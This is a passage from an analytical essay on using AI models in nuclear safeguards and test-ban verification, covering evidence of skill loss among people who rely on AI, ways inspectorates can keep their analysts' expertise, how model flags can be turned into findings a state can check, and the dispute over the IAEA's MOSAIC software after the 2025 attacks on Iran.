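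Evidence about newcomers comes mostly from short experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz soon afterwards, according to an account of the study published by the AI company Anthropic. They were also worse at finding faults in code, a skill they would need to check a machine's work. On average, using AI didn't save them significant time.

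In an experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people practised fraction problems for several minutes, some with a chatbot that had the answers. Those people then lost the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, they got 71 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent for the others. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so the gap probably reflects missed practice and less effort. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its screening removed more of the weak participants from the group without AI.

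How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested something closer to open-source analysis. People judged news items better with an AI's help, but their unaided ability to spot fakes got worse, while their unaided ability to recognise genuine items stayed about the same. An analyst with the same pattern would do well on most days, when the material is genuine, but would do badly if a state planted a forgery.

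By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Why verification bodies are exposed

None of this research tested safeguards analysts, and it isn't clear whether anyone has measured deskilling among them. In 2018 Gastelum and colleagues wrote that they had studied inspectors' fieldwork extensively but hadn't done the same for analysts at headquarters. A safeguards organisation therefore has to rely on evidence from other professions, and its own circumstances are in some ways worse than theirs.

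Organisations lose expertise partly because staff leave. The OPCW, for example, generally limits its staff to seven years' service. In an organisation with such a rule and steady recruitment, about half the staff who knew the work before the AI model was introduced would be gone in three and a half years, and all of them in seven. The organisation could lose its last experienced reviewers before it had finished evaluating the model.

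Secrecy makes it harder to replace the cases that analysts learned from during routine review. Doctors can publish difficult cases and learn from colleagues in other hospitals, but an inspectorate can't circulate footage from a reprocessing plant. Even inside the organisation, an analyst who works on one country may not be allowed to see the files on another, so only the few people who worked on a case may learn from it.

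Real violations are also too rare for reviewers to learn from on the job. A hospital can calculate a detection rate every month, and the Polish researchers noticed a possible loss of skill only because such figures existed. An inspectorate has no comparable rate for diversions, so its reviewers could lose much of their ability to recognise diversions without any change in its published results.

### Passing knowledge to the next inspector

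Sandia National Laboratories has tested how well inspectors might pass on what they saw, using its own employees as stand-ins. According to Sandia's *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line*, each participant spent 12 minutes with each of four boards covered in pictures of industrial-looking parts. Some took notes by hand, some took photographs and some did both. Two days or six months later, they got their notes back and looked for changes in a similar set of boards. In another version, the notes went to someone who had never seen the original boards, as they would if a different team made the next inspection.

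People detected more changes when their notes combined writing with something visual, such as a sketch. Cameras made them more accurate but slower, and more confident even when they were wrong. People using cameras also often lost track of where on the board a photographed object had been. The researchers recommend labelling each photograph with where in the building it was taken and from what direction.

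The experiments tested memory for objects, so they show how to pass on a description of a room but not the sense that something in it is odd. That sense is tacit knowledge, which people often can't write down. Inspectors can still record what was ordinary, for example that the spare cask always stands by the east door, so that the next team can compare it with what they find.

### Keeping people in practice

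Regularly reviewing footage without the model is the most direct way for experienced reviewers to keep their skills. If 20 reviewers each review one month of footage a year this way, and each month of footage takes three person-days, the total is 60 person-days a year. Much of this need not be extra work, because the organisation already needs some full reviews to find out what the model misses.

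Practice without AI may not be enough, however. The Polish doctors did nearly half their procedures without AI after it arrived, and their detection still fell. If the fall was real, this practice didn't prevent it. Reviewers should therefore get feedback as well as practice, which means planting test events in the footage and telling each reviewer afterwards what they missed.

Archived and invented cases can give newcomers the feedback that the job lacks. A trainee who works through 100 old cases in a fortnight and learns the answer to each gets more correction than a working analyst might get in years. Most cases should be ordinary, or the trainee will learn to see violations where there are none. Some should be like the Syrian cotton mill, where suspicion was reasonable but wrong. If a veteran needs a day to prepare each case, 100 cases take about five months, though the organisation can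 use them for years. Nobody seems to have tested such a course on safeguards staff. Invented cases contain only the tricks that their writers can imagine, so several people should write them, including someone who has worked for an operator.

Pairing a novice with a veteran is slower. In one arrangement, the novice reviews a stretch of complete footage, the veteran then reviews the same stretch, and they discuss each place where only one of them stopped. At two hours a week, this takes each of them about 90 hours a year. There is good support for the method in the example of the physicists who could build their laser only after spending time with someone who had done it, but veterans also pass on bad habits. The novice should still take the tests with known answers, so that the veteran's opinion isn't the only standard.

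Liu and colleagues' results suggest letting the model give hints if it is available during training. For example, it could indicate that there is something to find between midnight and 4 a.m. and leave the trainee to find it.

To keep the organisation from forgetting, reviewers can record why they overruled a model. A useful entry gives the model's output, the reviewer's decision, the fact behind it and the outcome once it is known. A note such as "Lamps out from 21:10, cask gate not visible" takes a minute to write and, unlike "Looked wrong", still makes sense to a stranger ten years later. The log should include overrides that turned out to be mistakes, or new staff will learn that veterans are always right. The Sandia experiments offer some indirect support for such notes, especially those with a marked picture attached. The organisation should also record the incident behind each review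 rule and require anyone who wants to drop the rule to address that record first.

An inspectorate could test its whole organisation by switching off its model for a week each year, as if it had failed. It would find out whether anyone still knew how to use the old review software, and how quickly a backlog grew. Aviation offers a precedent. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how the American aviation regulator tells operators that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills. The exercise would slow work for a week, so the inspectorate shouldn't hold it at its most sensitive sites unless it has extra staff. No trial has shown how often such exercises are necessary.

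### Skills that are worth giving up

Some loss of skill is acceptable in exchange for a better tool. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, argue that much of what people call deskilling is "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest, as they did with calculators. An endoscopist who scans less for small growths may take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if an institution doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the tool fails or misleads, and they recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI.

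They overstate the evidence when they say the Polish study shows that reallocation is already happening, because nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* makes a similar case for AI in medicine, but it is an opinion paper.

The argument does fit some verification work. A program finds duplicate frames better than any person, and no other judgement depends on being able to do it by eye, so an inspectorate can let that skill go. Watching ordinary footage is different, because it also teaches reviewers what an odd day looks like. Analysts may still gain more than they lose if they spend the time saved on following up discrepancies or calling machine manufacturers, but not if the organisation uses the savings to cut posts.

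To find out which is happening, the organisation should test its reviewers before it introduces the model and every year afterwards. One test should measure how many events they find in complete footage without help, and another the skill that the extra time is meant to build, such as explaining old discrepancies whose causes are known. If detection falls but explanation improves, skill has probably moved from one task to the other, and the organisation can decide whether to accept that. It is losing expertise if detection falls and nothing improves. Each round needs about 150 independent judgements to give a four-in-five chance of noticing a fall in detection from 75 to 60 per cent.

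Reviewers who do worse could then spend two weeks without the model and take a new test. A quick recovery would suggest that they had only changed their habits. If they don't recover, they need retraining.

Recruits have no earlier score, so an inspectorate has to compare them with one another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes linking records of how people use AI to tests of what they can do without it, while varying the kind of help they get. An inspectorate could have half its recruits review complete footage for their first six months and give the other half the model from the start, then test everyone without it. With ten recruits a year, it would need several years or a joint study with another inspectorate to get a clear answer. It should start while it still has veterans who can judge the recruits' work.

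## Who draws the conclusion, and how it is defended

A well-trained reviewer can correctly conclude that fuel has left the pond but fail to persuade anyone else. If the finding reaches the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the agency, the accused state will dispute it and the others will have to decide whom to believe. Their decision can have serious consequences. The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear obligations on 12 June 2025, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025), and Israel attacked the next day. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry later claimed that statements by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had "paved the way" for the attacks, Iran International also reported.

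An accused state will ask for reasons, which are hard to get from either a model or an inspector's intuition. If a model gives a picture a score of 0.94, its developers can print out every number in the model, but nobody can tell from those millions of numbers why the picture got that score. Inspectors often can't explain their hunches either, and the reasons they later offer may have little to do with what prompted them.

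Anyone who has the model can run it again on the same picture and measure how often it has been wrong about other pictures. An inspector's judgement can't be rerun this way, but a colleague can ask what the inspector noticed, and the inspector can look for a fact that would settle the matter. A government that expects bias will not accept a model's high score or an inspector's twenty years of experience as proof. Both are good reasons to look further, but the finding then has to rest on what the inspectors discover.

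### What the rules require

The IAEA's clearest statement about AI, in its January 2025 workshop report, is that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The report also calls for people to keep control of the findings.

This isn't a binding rule. A disclaimer attributes the views in the report to the authors or participants, and the introduction presents them as material for the IAEA's internal policies. The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that today's models aren't good enough, an objection that a better model would remove, or that people must answer for an accusation against a state, however accurate the model is. The call for human control fits the second reading better, but a government that cares about the difference should ask the agency to settle it in a formal policy.

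Under paragraph 18 of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the CTBTO's data centre provides its event lists and bulletins "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". Those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". The centre can report where an event happened and how closely it meets the criteria for screening out natural and non-nuclear events, but each government decides for itself whether it was a nuclear test.

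The same paragraph requires the centre to use both automatic processing and "interactive human analysis", so replacing its analysts with software would depart from the text. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force, but the CTBTO already works this way.

Governments can judge for themselves only if they can see the evidence. The treaty, whose text appears in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), gives every party equal access to all the stored data, raw and processed. Any party can also ask for the centre's processing techniques and, under the Protocol, have its own software installed there. A state accused of a test could therefore run a different program on the raw recordings and publish a rival analysis. The treaty urges states to try to clear up a concern before they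 request an inspection. An Executive Council of 51 states considers complaints and needs a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, to decide matters of substance.

The IAEA can't share its evidence as openly as earthquake recordings are shared. Those recordings contain few secrets, but footage from a fuel plant may reveal commercial methods or help someone build a weapon. Other governments therefore see mostly the agency's account of its evidence, so the agency has to build a case that would still convince someone who examined the evidence more closely.

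### From a hunch or a flag to evidence

Suppose the model flags a picture from the fuel pond at 02:10 on 9 May, because a large covered object is standing by the cask gate. Or suppose the model flags nothing and a reviewer stops at the same picture. The organisation can treat the two cases alike:

1. The reviewer records the flag or hunch before looking any further, with the model's version and score or a note of what caught the eye. People easily adjust their memory of a first impression to fit what they learn later.
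2. The reviewer writes down rival explanations and what each one predicts. The object might be a loaded cask, an empty cask on trial or a pump under a sheet. A loaded cask should set off the radiation detector at the gate, and a pump should appear in the maintenance records.
3. The evaluation group compares these predictions with the seals, detector readings and declarations it already has. It also makes sure that two pieces of evidence don't come from the same source, as when a press article and an analyst's note both repeat one tip.
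4. The agency asks the state. "What passed through the cask gate between 5 and 11 May?" is better than "Was this an empty cask?", which supplies an answer. The state needs enough detail to reply properly, but it doesn't need to know the model's threshold.
5. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the agency seeks access or new samples. Baker notes that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in states with an additional protocol, where the political bar is lower. A new sample is valuable because it doesn't depend on the original flag, and a second laboratory can repeat the analysis.
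6. The agency concludes only from what others can check. A simple test is to delete the score and the hunch from the file and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Some invented figures show why one check is seldom enough. Suppose the odds that a covered object at the gate is undeclared fuel are 1 to 200. A loaded cask sets off the detector 95 per cent of the time, and a harmless object does so 2 per cent of the time. If the detector goes off, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, to about 1 to 4. A harmless explanation is still about four times as likely, even though the flag and the detector both point to undeclared fuel. If the detector stays silent, the odds fall to about 1 to 3,900. The most useful next check is one for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

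Analysts also need permission to leave a question open. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons work, describes a 2005 exercise called Rocky Ridge in which American and British weapons experts measured unidentified objects. The experts then received declarations like those a state might make under a treaty. For each object, they agreed whether the measurements were consistent with the declaration, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. They learned what the objects were only afterwards. An inspectorate could rehearse its own cases in the same way.

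If a state refuses access, "cannot tell" may be the only honest finding. Free Press Journal's *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran nuclear sites will resume* reports that in June 2026, a year after the war, Iran was still barring inspectors from its enrichment sites, although Grossi indicated that they would eventually get in. Anyone can check that a state has refused, and the refusal may break an agreement, but it doesn't show where the uranium has gone.

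### What the file should contain

A log of overrides helps an organisation remember when its analysts disagreed with the model, but a file that may be used to persuade a government should also explain why an analyst deferred to the model. Analysts usually explain deferring less fully than overriding, because agreeing with a model does not look like a decision.

| | Analyst overrules the model | Analyst defers to the model |
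|---|---|---|
| Original material | The picture or recording, and the model's version, score and threshold | The same |
| Analyst's own view | What the analyst concluded before seeing the score | The same, even if it was only a doubt |
| Reason | A fact that a colleague can check, and how it affects this item | The model's tested error rates, and why those tests apply to this item |
| Extent of the human check | What the analyst examined to reach a different answer | Which periods or places a person looked at, and which nobody did |
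| What would change the decision | A record or measurement that would prove the analyst wrong | A record or measurement that would prove the model wrong |
| Second opinion | Before anyone dismisses a flag | If the analyst had doubts before seeing the score |

In the example of 9 May, "Agreed with model, no cask" would be a useless entry. A better one might read: "Model found no cask. I watched 01:00 to 03:00 and saw a covered object about two metres tall. The model detected 58 of 60 test casks on this camera, but none was covered." A reader can see from this that the test result doesn't apply and that the analyst shouldn't have deferred to the model.

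Nobody could write this much about every false alarm, such as a reflection on the water. One line is enough for a routine dismissal, but anything that reaches the evaluation group or leads to a letter needs a full entry. The state should receive a shorter version of that entry, which sets out the evidence against it but omits thresholds and informants' names.

### The dispute over Mosaic and Palantir

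The IAEA had to publicly defend its use of software after the attacks on Iran. *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*, an article on the partisan website Transcend Media Service, made the strongest allegation. Citing another site, the article said that the Board's resolution of 12 June had reportedly drawn on Mosaic, a $50 million AI system from the American data-analysis company Palantir that sifted satellite images, social media and personnel logs to predict nuclear threats. The journalist Kit Klarenberg thought it "highly probable" that false data in the system had triggered unjustified inspections, but he didn't identify any such inspection.

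MOSAIC exists, but it was the IAEA's own programme to modernise its safeguards software, not a Palantir product. Klarenberg quotes a 2017 IAEA document that describes more than 20 projects, which he says cost about €41 million. One collects inspectors' records from the field. Another, the Collaborative Analysis Platform, lets analysts search and cross-check information from many sources. He also quotes a 2018 Bloomberg report that placed a Palantir tool at the programme's "analytical core", and writes that Palantir's software helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections.

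The passages he quotes describe software for searching, linking and displaying information, not for deciding whether a state is complying. But a tool that helps choose which sites to inspect still has influence. The head of a British verification consultancy warned Bloomberg that if you put a false assumption into such a system, "you'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real."

The case against Iran also included physical evidence. The Board acted after the IAEA said that Iran had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Samples that inspectors took at two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin, in 2019 and 2020 contained uranium particles. Software may have helped analysts connect the sites, but nobody needed it to find Turquzabad, because Israel's prime minister had named it in a 2018 speech to the United Nations. Iran could fairly object that this tip came from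 a hostile government, but that would not be an objection to the software.

Grossi replied to his critics at a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025. He rejected the claim that an IAEA report led to war and said there was "nothing fundamentally different" in it from earlier reports, as the UN's video record shows (UNifeed, *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser*, 2025). Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons* (2025) quotes him as saying that the agency's reports reflect "technical facts, not political judgments". According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary that carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, he answered a question about Palantir by saying that AI helps to filter and order sources such as scientific publications, while inspectors draw the conclusions. The following week he told France 24 (2025) that "our conclusions are made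 by human inspectors, not machines".

The published descriptions of MOSAIC fit his account, and the critics identified no finding made by a machine. His reply leaves open how much software determines which evidence the inspectors see.

### Whether a human conclusion is enough

Suppose a model ranks every article, image and trade record about a country, and inspectors see only the top of the list. If they visit a site on that list and find enriched uranium, it matters little what led them there, because the state can dispute the sample and another laboratory can test it. Inspectors have always depended on information that others selected. Baker describes how they receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have interests of their own. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning course *Arms control and EDT* suggests that AI could make arms control more objective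 by reducing human error and bias.

This is a good defence of accusations, but most safeguards conclusions are reassurances. When the IAEA concludes that it has found no sign of undeclared activity, it relies on the model not having discarded such a sign. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a state has a secret plant. If the model would flag such a plant to the inspectors 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1 per cent. If the model would flag it only 30 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.7 per cent, even if the inspectors who sign the conclusion are just as careful.

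An accusation can also be true but unfair. If a model's flags lead inspectors to visit one country three times as often as a similar one, they will find about three times as many discrepancies there, just as analysts saw more trucks in Iraq when satellites took more pictures. Grossi told an IAEA symposium that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right and impartial", Nuclear Engineering International reported. An inspector can often tell whether a flagged item is right, but checking that the model is impartial requires comparing what it flags and discards in different countries.

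States may reject a method they can't examine. The EU course calls it an open question whether they will accept analysis from "opaque" algorithms. It also cites an internal IAEA poll in which 86 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI could help with surveillance, but a state under suspicion may not share that confidence.

Inspectors' minds are opaque too, but states have some say over who the inspectors are. Under the test-ban Protocol, states would learn the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors and could refuse any who had not yet been named for a particular inspection. The Protocol has no such procedure for refusing an AI model.

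Access to the technology is unequal too. A country with a large AI industry may have built the model, or may have specialists who can find its faults, while a small country has to trust the results. The test-ban treaty gives every party the same data and techniques, but these are of little use to a government without seismologists, so its Protocol also provides for help in learning to analyse the data. If a safeguards model were open to everyone, a state that planned to cheat could test ways of hiding its activities on it.

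Daley (2026) offers a possible compromise in *Proving the Negative*, an article about verifying future limits on AI. A panel that the parties trust would test the system, keep sensitive methods secret, and publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. For the IAEA, such a panel could report how often a model misses planted examples in different countries and how much unfiltered material people have reviewed.

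Daley concedes that this fails if the parties don't trust the panel, and that no test can determine how much uncertainty governments should accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected a political judgement about acceptable risk, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

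Having a person draw the conclusion is enough for an accusation based on evidence others can check. If the conclusion is that there is no sign of a violation, people also need to have looked at material the model didn't select, or to have measured how much the model misses.

### How allies fell out over a warhead

Even close allies can lose confidence in each other while they check a weapon. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States and Britain rehearsed the verified dismantling of a nuclear warhead in 2010 and 2011. The United States played Tachonia, which sent the monitors, and Britain played Avalonia, which owned the warhead. They spent 18 months negotiating the equipment and procedures. In November 2011 the monitors visited a working British nuclear facility to verify the dismantling of a mock-up containing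 real nuclear material and simulated explosives.

Both sides had to trust the equipment. The hosts had to certify it for use in their facility, where it might endanger people or reveal secrets. The monitors had to authenticate it, which meant making sure it worked as described and nobody had tampered with it. The National Nuclear Security Administration acknowledges that these aims conflict. Each time one side hands over a device, the other gets a chance to alter it.

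The monitors and hosts also disagreed about who had to justify what. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which quotes Hauck and Russell, the monitors hadn't expected to explain why they performed certain checks or rejected certain equipment. The hosts expected an equal part in authentication, because a mishandled check could wrongly suggest that they had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' requests "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them, and the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

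This was a single exercise, and the account rests on the participants' impressions. But the participants were allies who could legally share nuclear secrets, and they were only playing parts. A real inspection of a suspected state would begin with much less trust. An AI model could provoke the same quarrel. The inspectorate would want to keep its tests of the model private so that the state couldn't learn the model's weak points, but the state would want to see the tests because a false alarm could lead to a wrongful accusation.

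Two earlier visits in the same programme suggest that prepared answers don't help much. At the Pantex plant in Texas in 2006, the hosts gave scripted replies, and the visitors initially wondered whether they were talking to real staff. Their confidence improved as they got more information in response to their questions. At Burghfield in England in 2002, the hosts let suitably briefed staff answer for themselves, and no secrets came out despite some searching questions. A state that asks how a model affected its case may be similarly doubtful of a standard paragraph about human oversight.

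Working on the method together before a dispute seems more promising. Britain and Norway jointly designed two prototypes of an information barrier, a device that reports whether an object has the declared properties without revealing the underlying measurements. They tested both in Norway in June 2009, according to the UK government (2010). The IAEA can't design its models jointly with every state it inspects, but it could agree in advance who may test them, who sees the results and which decisions inspectors have to justify. It could also invite experts from several countries, including some that distrust it, to try to fool a model with altered images before inspectors use it.
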